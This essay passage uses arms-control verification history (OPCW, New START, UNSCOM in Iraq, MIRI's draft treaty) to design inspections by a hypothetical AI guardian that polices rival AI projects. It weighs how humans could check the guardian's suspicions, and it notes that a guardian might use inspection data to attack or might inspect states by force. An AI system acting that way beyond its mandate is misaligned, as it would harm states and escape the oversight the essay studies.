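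### When the guardian makes the request

OPCW staff cannot start a challenge inspection. They knew the most about the gaps in Syria's declaration, but they had to wait for a member state to request an inspection, and no state did. An AI guardian could have the power to start inspections itself. This would remove much of the political reluctance, since a guardian has no embassy for the accused state to close and no military laboratory for it to inspect in return.

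An AI guardian could also deal with the fear of finding nothing by making visits common. A government might request one challenge inspection in a generation, so finding nothing would be humiliating. Suppose the published rules allow a guardian 200 challenge visits a year to buildings that use a lot of electricity. It chooses 150 by lottery and 50 because it suspects something, and does not reveal which are which. An innocent host could assume that it had probably been chosen by lottery. The rules would also protect informers, because even a guilty host could not be sure that anyone had informed on it.

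The drawback is that at least 150 visits a year would go to places that nobody suspects. The lottery also finds very little by itself if a dangerous project can be small, because many buildings could then house one. If 10,000 buildings are eligible, each has a 1.5% chance of a lottery visit in a given year. If a million are eligible, the chance falls to 0.015%, and the lottery does little except disguise the other 50 visits.

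Political reluctance also has a benefit, because a government that fears embarrassment will not demand to search a foreign laboratory on a whim. A guardian without that fear needs some other restraint, and the Convention's blocking vote could be one. A council of governments would have 12 hours to stop a visit, but I expect it would block very little, because it would be judging evidence that the guardian had gathered and probably understood better than the council did.

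Reviewing the visits afterwards would be a better check, because reviewers could compare the visits made on suspicion with those chosen by lottery. If both found violations equally often, or the lottery visits found them more often, the guardian's suspicions would be no better than chance, and the council could cut its allowance for the next year. A low number of violations alone would not count against the guardian, since successful deterrence would also leave few to find.

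An AI guardian instructed to interfere as little as possible, like Tegmark's gatekeeper, might still put off an intrusive inspection much as a foreign ministry would. If one country had built the guardian, its rivals would probably also treat every challenge as an accusation by that country.

The Convention's timetable would also need to change, even though drafters have already proposed challenge inspections for data centres. Inspectors watching the gates can stop a lorry full of chips, but someone could send a trained model out over a network cable or carry it out in a pocket that inspectors are not allowed to search. The host would have to disconnect the building from the network as soon as it received notice, and the rules would have to allow searches of people for storage devices. Inspecting randomly chosen rooms would help detect thousands of hidden chips, which take up space, but would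 hardly help detect a copied file.

A guardian with all these powers would still have to decide where to make its 50 visits. In Syria the inspectors got their leads from archives and former weapons experts, but the government hiding the weapons had controlled access to both for 11 years. A guardian would need to hear from experts like these while the project was still running.

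## New START: data exchanges checked by sampling

Random inspections work much better when inspectors can choose from a list, because they find little when a forbidden project could be in any of a million buildings. Under New START, a treaty signed in 2010, the United States and Russia told each other how many nuclear warheads each of their long-range missiles carried, and each could open and check up to ten of the other's missiles a year. For about nine years, these few inspections gave both governments good evidence about hundreds of weapons. The inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

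### What each side declared

The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. "Deployed" roughly means ready for use, like a missile in its silo. The treaty also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, because a country with hundreds of spare silos could have refilled them quickly.

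New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. An earlier treaty, START I, had assigned a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type, so its totals could be far from the real ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that in July 2009 the official count for the United States was over 5,900 warheads, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

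New START made an exception for bombers and counted each as one warhead, although the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives their maximum load as 16 to 20. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so a count of the weapons actually loaded would usually have been zero.

Each side sent the other a full set of data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, and a complete update every six months. In between, it had to report most changes within five days, for example when a crew took a missile out of its silo for repair. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, so the other side could track a particular missile from one base to another. The five-day rule did not cover changes in the number of warheads on a missile.

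Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check these data. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections, at places such as storage depots and repair plants, which held only non-deployed weapons.

### Counting warheads under a cover

The rules had to let inspectors count a missile's warheads without seeing what the warheads looked like. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the US Senate, sets out the procedure.

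The inspectors land at an agreed airport and name the base they want to visit, usually within four hours. Within an hour of that, the host must freeze the base. It may not take missiles away, open silo doors, or start adding or removing warheads. At the base the inspectors choose one missile, and the freeze ends for the others.

If the missile is in a silo, the inspectors can use a satellite receiver to confirm that it is the right one. They watch the silo door open from no more than 50 metres away. They may look inside any vehicle that approaches, to check that it is not bringing or removing warheads.

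The host then usually removes the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, and drives it to a special building while the inspectors watch the vehicle. The inspectors first check that the building contains no other warheads, then watch or seal its entrances while the host works inside, out of their sight. The host puts a cover over each warhead. The covers may be soft or rigid, but they must not obscure how many warheads there are. The inspectors can measure a rigid cover before it goes on, presumably so that nobody can hide two warheads under it.

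Each inspector may now look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away, and count the covered shapes. If the host says one of them is a decoy or ballast, it must show that the object isn't nuclear, which it may do by letting the inspectors use a neutron detector. Afterwards the inspectors search the building again in case someone has left a warhead outside the front section.

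On the same visit, the inspectors can ask to see one launcher that the host has declared empty. If it contains a missile, they may count that missile's warheads too.

### Why ten checks can test a list of 400

In early 2026, the United States had 400 land-based missiles deployed, each carrying one warhead, and about half could have carried three, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Suppose a country with such a force secretly puts three warheads on 20 of its missiles, and inspectors pick ten missiles at random.

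The chance that the first missile inspected matches the list is 380 in 400. If it does, 379 of the remaining 399 also match, and so on down to 371 of 391 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 59.5% chance that the inspectors see nothing wrong, so they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile.

For a list of N items with d false entries, of which inspectors check n at random, the general formula is:

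chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n items from N. If the 20 missiles stay overloaded and the inspectors make a fresh draw each year, the chance rises to 79% over three years. For other numbers of overloaded missiles, the formula gives:

| Overloaded missiles out of 400 | Extra warheads | Chance of detection in one year | Over three years |
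| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5% | 7% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% | 32% |
| 20 | 40 | 40% | 79% |
| 60 | 120 | 81% | 99% |

The length of the list makes almost no difference. If there were 4,000 missiles and 200 of them were overloaded, ten checks would still have about a 40% chance of finding one. What matters is the share of entries that are false, and a country has to falsify many entries to gain much. Even 120 extra warheads would be less than 8% of the treaty's limit. (How high the chance of detection must be to deter a cheat is another matter.)

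The formula assumes that inspectors choose at random, that the host can't correct a false entry between the choice and the check, and that an inspector who looks at an overloaded missile will notice. The freeze on the base and the search of the building were meant to make the second and third assumptions true. The first was only roughly true, because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases and inspectors could choose only from missiles that were at the base they had named. They couldn't check a submarine's missiles while it was on patrol, for example. These limits lowered the real chance of detection somewhat, though good intelligence about which base to visit would have raised it.

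The largest assumption by far is that the list is complete. If a country hides 20 missiles in a forest and accurately lists the other 400, d is zero and the chance of detection is also zero.

### What kept the list complete

New START had no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. Inspectors could return to a site that the host had taken off the list to check that it hadn't gone back to its old use, but they had no right to visit a place that had never been listed. Each country relied on its own satellites and other national technical means to find hidden missiles.

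The treaty made this easier in several ways. A country had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which gave the other side time to point a satellite at the gate. Missiles could be kept only at certain kinds of declared site, except during journeys of up to 30 days between them. A country that scrapped a bomber by cutting off its wing or tail had to leave the pieces in the open for 60 days.

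Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, for example by blinding or jamming a satellite, and not to hide weapons from them. The ban on hiding weapons allowed weather shelters and ordinary covers at missile bases, because a complete ban would have disrupted normal work there.

*Nukes Without Limits?*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the promise also reassured each government that the other wasn't attacking the satellites that would warn of a nuclear launch. Now that the promise has lapsed, a warning satellite that stops working could look like the start of a war.

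By design, New START did not limit or track warheads once they had come off their launchers, and its inspections did not cover them. A country could therefore keep as many in storage as it liked. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 stored weapons onto its bombers, hundreds of them within days or weeks, and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia has similar options. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

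### Nine years of inspections and six without

Each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that by 2020 the two had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications. Both announced that they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline.

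The two countries did have disputes. In 2018 Russia complained about how the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers so that they no longer counted. The complaint had some substance, at least about the tubes, since Congress provided $62 million in 2025 to turn them back into nuclear launchers.

Each government let the other's inspectors in because it wanted to send its own. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff at the negotiations, told CFR that without inspections, intelligence estimates span a wider range and commanders ask for more weapons to be safe. Russia presumably faced the same problem.

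In 2020 the two countries agreed to halt inspections because of Covid-19. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American disarmament group. On 31 January 2023 the State Department found that Russia was violating the treaty by keeping inspectors out. Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) notes that this was the first time the United States had accused Russia of breaching New START.

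Three weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, but it stopped sending data and notifications. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the United States stopped most of its own notifications on 1 June.

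The period that followed gives a rough idea of how much the inspections had added, because satellites alone could apparently rule out a large violation but not a small one. American officials still had satellites and saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but they could no longer confirm the number of warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the State Department thought Russia had probably been under the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of 2022. For 2024, the department assessed that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number.

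Nothing binding has replaced the treaty. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States instead wants a "modernized" treaty and has called for China to take part.

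On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirms that no negotiations had begun by December.

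### A banned missile after the inspectors had left

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The ban had no end date, but the treaty limited inspections to 13 years, and they ended in 2001, long before the ban did.

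In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for use at sea or in the air, and over distances of less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Only someone who connected the two sets of tests would have seen that Russia was developing a banned weapon. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

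Continued inspections might not have caught the 9M729, because inspectors had worked mainly from a list of sites connected with the old missiles, and a new missile could have been kept away from those sites. But inspections would at least have given the two governments more evidence than an accusation and a denial. A guardian's rules against building a rival AI would presumably have no end date either, so its inspections shouldn't have one.

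### What a guardian could check by sampling

A 2.5% chance a year of finding one overloaded missile was good enough for New START, but a guardian must not miss even one rival AI project. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false entry in a list of 400, it would have to check 380 entries, so sampling would save little work.

An AI guardian could also check much more often. Suppose a data centre lists 400 computing jobs a day, and 20 of them secretly belong to a forbidden training run. Ten random checks a day would have a 79% chance of finding at least one of the 20 within three days. American inspectors would have needed three years to reach the same chance with missiles. After ten days the chance would be over 99%. If only one job in 400 were forbidden, however, ten checks a day for a month would have only about a 53% chance of finding it.

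These figures hold only if the guardian can recognise a forbidden job when it sees one. New START's inspectors only had to count shapes under a cover, and the host could hide everything else. A guardian would need to see something of the computing work itself, which is what a company most wants to keep secret.

The freeze would also need to work differently. Under New START, the host had to stop work within an hour of learning which base the inspectors wanted. Removing a warhead takes a crew hours, so the host could not do much to prepare. An operator could delete a file in seconds, so the guardian would have to check records that the operator had already handed over or could not alter.

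A ban on concealment would also be hard to write. Hiding a missile from a satellite at a test range is suspicious, but data centres encrypt their customers' work for ordinary reasons. An exception for normal practice, like the treaty's exception for covers at missile bases, could exempt almost everything the guardian needs to see.

The guardian could avoid the gap that New START left for stored warheads by requiring declarations of chips in warehouses as well as chips in use. If it counted only running chips, a state could stay within its limit for years while stockpiling chips in a depot, then install them all at once. Trained models would need similar rules, because a developer could lawfully train several models just below a limit and have most of the work done if the limit ever disappeared.

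Russia ended New START's inspections by refusing to admit inspectors, and the United States could do little except withhold its own data in return. A guardian with enough power would not have to accept a state's withdrawal. But it could not offer the right to inspect the other side just as closely, which had made the inspections acceptable to both countries. A state that opened its data centres to a guardian would learn nothing about the guardian in exchange, and might learn little about its rivals unless the rules gave it a share of the results. If the state then decided that the arrangement was no longer worth having, the guardian would have to let it leave or inspect it by force.

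## Iraq from 1991 to 2003: compelled inspection and espionage

Inspectors have come closest to having a guardian's powers in Iraq, after the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) made inspection a condition of the ceasefire and kept an embargo on Iraqi exports until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. If Iraq refused, it risked another war. The inspections largely succeeded, since Iraq no longer had significant stocks of banned weapons when the United States invaded in 2003 to remove them. But the inspections did not convince the American government that Iraq had disarmed, and its intelligence agencies had used them to spy on Iraq.

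### Inspectors who chose their own sites

Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range above 150 km. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose to add. Iraq had to give up whatever was banned. The IAEA received similar powers over the nuclear programme that its earlier inspections had missed. Unlike the OPCW, UNSCOM did not have to wait for a government to request a visit, and Iraq had no right to inspect anyone in return.

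The leaders of the UN weapons inspections in Iraq thought they might finish in as little as a year. Weiner (1999) reported in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years without finishing.

Iraq also had to accept permanent monitoring, so that it could not quietly rebuild what the inspectors had destroyed. It objected for two years and gave way in November 1993. UNSCOM catalogued important machines and put cameras in factories, such as short-range missile plants, that could make both lawful and banned goods. From 1996 a relay system sent the pictures to UNSCOM's Baghdad office.

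The inspectors' right to go anywhere was weaker in practice. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop a team from leaving a building with documents about nuclear weapons work. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* records that in 1998 the UN agreed to special procedures for eight presidential sites. UNSCOM had no troops, so it could report obstruction but had to leave any punishment to governments.

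### Destroying the weapons and the proof

Iraq first planned to declare only what it thought the inspectors already knew, as recommended by Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programmes. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the undeclared items, along with records that could have proved the destruction. The CIA later concluded that Iraq had been trying to make its false declarations true after the fact. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025) draws on the CIA's assessments and on tapes that Saddam made of his own meetings.

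This ruined Iraq's chance of proving its innocence later. In November 1995 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that inspectors had established that Iraq made 200 biological bombs, and that Iraq now had to prove it had destroyed them. If inspectors can't find a bomb, they can't tell from the gap in the accounts whether its owner destroyed it or hid it.

UNSCOM had already made progress on the biological programme on its own. It set out its suspicions in a report in April 1995. In May, Aziz advised Saddam to admit the programme because the gap in Iraq's story was embarrassing Russia and France, the Security Council members more sympathetic to Iraq. In July, Iraq admitted the programme but denied having put any biological agent into weapons.

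Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995. He told the inspectors and American intelligence that Iraq had made biological warheads for missiles, and that it had begun a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb after invading Kuwait in 1990. Iraqi officials tried to guess what he might reveal and hurried to admit it. They packed documents, photographs and computer disks into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and hinted that the inspectors should look there.

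Vice-President Dick Cheney later cited the episode as evidence that defectors often reveal more than inspections do. The dates only partly support him, because Iraq admitted the biological programme a month before Kamel left. His defection led Iraq to disclose the weapons themselves and gave it a reason to stop holding back. The CIA eventually concluded that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, though, the new disclosures persuaded Western governments that Iraq was an expert deceiver and probably still had something to hide.

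### The eavesdropping

UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq hid its weapons, which led it to Saddam's bodyguards. The organisations that hid the weapons also protected him, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs.

Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, report what American and UN officials confirmed. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine on UNSCOM's staff, proposed that inspectors carry radio scanners, and the chairman, Rolf Ekéus, approved the idea in 1996. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded what the scanners recorded. Some recordings contained warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming, but they were decoded too late for the inspectors to act on them.

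In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals to its National Security Agency. It passed the relevant parts to UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest. The rest included material that might help destabilise Saddam's government, though officials said that material had proved of little value.

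The United States therefore admitted collecting the information and keeping some of it, but denied that this had been the purpose. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports a State Department spokesman as saying that, to his understanding, the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to gather information for undermining the regime. Butler said that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. Even if both statements were true, Saddam would still have had reason to worry, because information collected to find weapons could also help someone find him.

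A second operation is less well established. In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the American technicians who ran UNSCOM's camera relay had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about this one, and that the intercepts had no connection with banned weapons. Butler, Ekéus and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about it, and the White House would not comment directly. If the report is correct, the permanent camera system that Iraq had accepted as proof of good behaviour also carried spying equipment.

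Ritter also alleged that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* noted that he did not provide proof of all his claims.

UNSCOM was vulnerable to being used for espionage because it depended on governments for intelligence, and a government that supplies the best equipment can also decide who sees the results. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that inspectors had always needed defectors' tips and satellite photographs to succeed. Keiger (2006) compared UNSCOM with the inspectors sent to Germany after the First World War and considered the lack of independent intelligence crucial in both cases.

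### The targets of December 1998

Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* records that the inspectors withdrew immediately before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes in December, although Iraq is often said to have expelled them.

The defence analyst William Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, counted only 13 facilities connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles among the 100 targets. Another 35 belonged to the air defences, and three were army bases that might support an invasion of Kuwait. The remaining 49 were part of the regime itself, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of particular guard battalions. Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM had prepared for inspecting specific buildings became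 the basis for the folders that pilots used to bomb them.

The target list is solid evidence of what the attackers wanted to hit. The claim about the folders is Arkin's allegation, based on conversations with almost a dozen officers and analysts. The United States had other sources, and it had bombed some of the same places in 1991. A White House spokesman said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for regime change. But the list included offices that the Americans had not known about eight years earlier, and UNSCOM had spent much of the intervening time studying those organisations.

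Inspected factories were also targeted. According to Arkin, the suspected missile plants on the target list were all under UNSCOM cameras, and UNSCOM had catalogued the equipment that Iraq would find hardest to replace. The American commander had insisted on bombing only sites identified with a high degree of certainty, a careful rule that nonetheless made well-inspected buildings more likely targets than well-hidden ones.

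### The return of the inspectors and the invasion

Iraq refused to let the inspectors back. In March 1999 a UN panel found that the inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes, though important gaps remained, especially for biological weapons. It recommended that monitoring be, if anything, more intrusive, and that UN employees carry it out where possible instead of experts on loan from governments. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, which could not enter Iraq for almost three years.

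Iraq readmitted inspectors after a Security Council resolution in November 2002, as American forces gathered nearby. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, described an almost frantic Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people for interview. The inspectors found missiles that could fly about 30 km further than the rules allowed. In January, MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) argued that inspections, monitoring and trade controls had kept Iraq's weapons capacity acceptably low. The United States invaded in March.

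Duelfer, the former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, then led the American search for the weapons and published the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). According to *US 'Almost All Wrong' on Weapons* (Priest and Pincus, 2004), the report found that the 1991 war and the UN inspections had destroyed Iraq's illicit weapons capability, and that Saddam had for the most part not tried to rebuild it. The country had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and the UN had destroyed Iraq's last biological weapons plant in 1996. In *Remarks on the Report on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Bush (2004) accepted that Iraq did not have the weapons, but stressed Duelfer's finding that Saddam meant to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

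### Why the inspections did not convince anyone

Iraq had lied so well for so long that a search that found nothing proved little. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons and thinks inspectors would miss them 80% of the time. A search that finds nothing should lower the analyst's confidence only to about 88%. If inspectors would miss the weapons only 20% of the time, the analyst's confidence should fall to about 64%. In 2002 American intelligence agencies were close to the first case. They had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, and Iraq's skill at concealment seemed to explain why.

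Duelfer attributed Iraq's behaviour to Saddam's wish to keep others guessing, mainly to deter Iran. RFE/RL reported his finding that even many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. This became the standard account, but later research has weakened it. Pauly found no new evidence for it in the Iraqi records. In a private meeting in 1998, Saddam worried that his own colleagues might think he still had weapons, and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

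Pauly thinks Saddam stopped co-operating because he had concluded that sanctions would never end. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in October 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam's government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the same trap, in which both new admissions and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Iraqi officials who were afraid of Saddam also had trouble carrying out whatever policy he chose.

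According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam also mistakenly assumed that the United States must know the real state of his programmes. American demands for proof would then have looked to him like an excuse.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a more general explanation. Monitoring that shows enough to prove a state's compliance may also show enough to help an attacker. They argue that fear of cheating cannot prevent arms control by itself, because a state could address that fear by letting inspectors look everywhere if doing so were not dangerous.

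In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. If monitoring reveals nothing that would be useful in a war, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect work that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal creates, G is how much the weapon would improve the cheat's position compared with having no deal, and k is the cost of the work. The discount factor δ, a little below 1, makes future gains count for slightly less.

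With δ = 0.99, λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the inspectors need at least a 33% chance of detection in each period. If secret work is twice as likely to succeed and nothing else changes, they need at least 87%.

When monitoring reveals military secrets, τ also has an upper limit, above which the monitoring state would do better to attack than to keep the deal. If compliance requires an 87% chance of detection but the inspected state is safe only up to 60%, no inspection rules will satisfy both sides.

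Coe and Vaynman find this pattern well beyond Iraq. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies could easily see one being built. The powers could not agree on aircraft limits, which would have required inspectors, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks were. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 INF Treaty became possible after negotiators agreed on narrower access and on a sensor that kept missile designs secret.

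Inspectors had to monitor Iraq extensively because it had the expertise to rebuild its weapons quickly and had fooled foreign intelligence before. But Iraq could safely accept only limited monitoring, because the inspectors needed to enter Saddam's palaces and question his security service while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places.

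This explains the confrontations of 1996 to 1998 well. It fits less well with the early 1990s, when Iraq also obstructed inspectors to hide evidence of real weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that full transparency would have prevented the war is also doubtful. President Bush said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam needed to go, and a clean inspection report would not have met that demand.

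Duelfer's teams searched Iraq after the invasion, when there was no longer a government for their discoveries to endanger, so their work does not prove the claim that inspectors could have learned enough at modest cost. They also did not find everything. American forces recovered almost 5,000 more old chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, though these were leftovers from the 1980s with little military importance.

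### When the inspector is also the enforcer

UNSCOM and the American air force were at least separate organisations, and the scandal of 1999 was about information passing from one to the other. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state was complying, though they cite UNSCOM as a warning that a rival may penetrate such a monitor. An AI guardian would not need intelligence from governments, which removes one cause of the leak. But if it both inspects and enforces, it could use everything it learns on a visit to plan an attack.

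The trade-off would be mild if the guardian could defeat any state without entering a data centre. An inspection would then give it hardly any extra military advantage, because the state would depend on the guardian's restraint whether or not it allowed inspections. If the guardian needed inspections to find backup generators or military command posts, a state would have much the same reason as Saddam to keep it out.

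A guardian whose only aim was to prevent rival AI projects would have no reason to attack a state that had none. The United States wanted to remove Iraq's ruler as well as its weapons, so disarming could not make Iraq safe. A guardian built by one government might have a similar second aim, or other governments might suspect that it did. Its published rules would have to allow penalties only for breaches of the AI rules.

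The rules could also keep what inspectors are looking for separate from a state's other security secrets. Iraq had the same organisation hide weapons and guard its leader, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding of weapons without exposing how the leader was protected. States could agree to keep large collections of chips out of military headquarters and leaders' homes, with a year or two to move any already there. Inspectors would then seldom need to enter such places, and a state that refused to move its chips would have to explain why.

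Iraq's missing records also suggest that a state that scraps chips or deletes a forbidden model should do it in front of inspectors, because it may be unable to prove later that it did. Even then, another copy of the model might exist, and the guardian would have to decide how much of that doubt to tolerate. In 1995 Saddam complained about inspectors who closed a file and then went looking for its key. An honest state would have the same complaint if the guardian could reopen settled questions without new evidence.

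## Draft inspection rules for AI projects

The most detailed inspection rules drafted so far for AI leave inspection and punishment to governments. They appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and its draft would stop such work everywhere, possibly for decades. Most of the rules cover large collections of chips, which a state can list and an inspector can count, but a few cover researchers, and those rules are much harder to keep within limits.

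### Limits on training and on chips

The draft uses the total number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model as a rough measure of danger. The drafters would have preferred to limit what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission, and anyone may carry out smaller ones. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Older models could stay in use, since people have already downloaded many of them, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ operations.

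To get permission for a training run, a developer would submit its training code and let officials examine its data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. They could not take away data or storage devices.

Under the rule for chips, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility the state has declared. States would have 120 days to gather these clusters and register the location, type and number of the chips, and would update the register every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction.

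Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit therefore does not affect hobbyists, and it makes a banned run on one small unregistered cluster very slow.

Companies would keep their chips under the draft, whereas the American consultants of 1946 wanted an international authority to own uranium mines. But the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a secret training run was for.

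### Where the rules come from

The draft lists precedents for each of its articles:

| Rule in the draft | Precedent |
| --- | --- |
| A numerical cap on training | The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons |
| A cap below what some parties already have | The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and START I |
| A register of chip clusters | The Washington treaty's lists of warships, and START I's exchange of site coordinates |
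| Monitoring of chip factories | The INF Treaty's inspectors at factory gates, and IAEA safeguards |
| Cameras and sensors in data centres | IAEA safeguards, and START I's sharing of data from missile tests |
| No interference with other states' satellites | The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences |
| Challenge inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Restrictions on research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some information secret from the moment anyone produced it |
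| Withdrawal after 12 months' notice | The Outer Space Treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention with its 90 days |

The drafters point out that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to such a rule, not that it will work for AI. Their withdrawal rule also goes well beyond the precedents it is based on. A departing state would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. North Korea left the NPT with thousands of used fuel rods still in the country, and this rule would prohibit the AI equivalent. But a state leaving in order to build a forbidden AI would have little reason to comply.

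### Who sends the inspectors, and who punishes

The challenge inspections are faster than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, instead of four and a half days after they land. Officials may search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

Getting permission for an inspection would be harder. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve it unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, although these two are the most able to build a superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused state no such veto.

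*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligence. The draft creates a council of 15 states that can approve an inspection by majority vote. Majority approval would work better against a great power, if one could be persuaded to sign.

The two versions also differ in who sees the information. In the website version, an international agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In the November text, the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The drafters think both governments would insist on checking for themselves, which is probably right. But every other member would be in something like Iraq's position in the 1990s, with its inspection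 data going straight to a foreign intelligence service.

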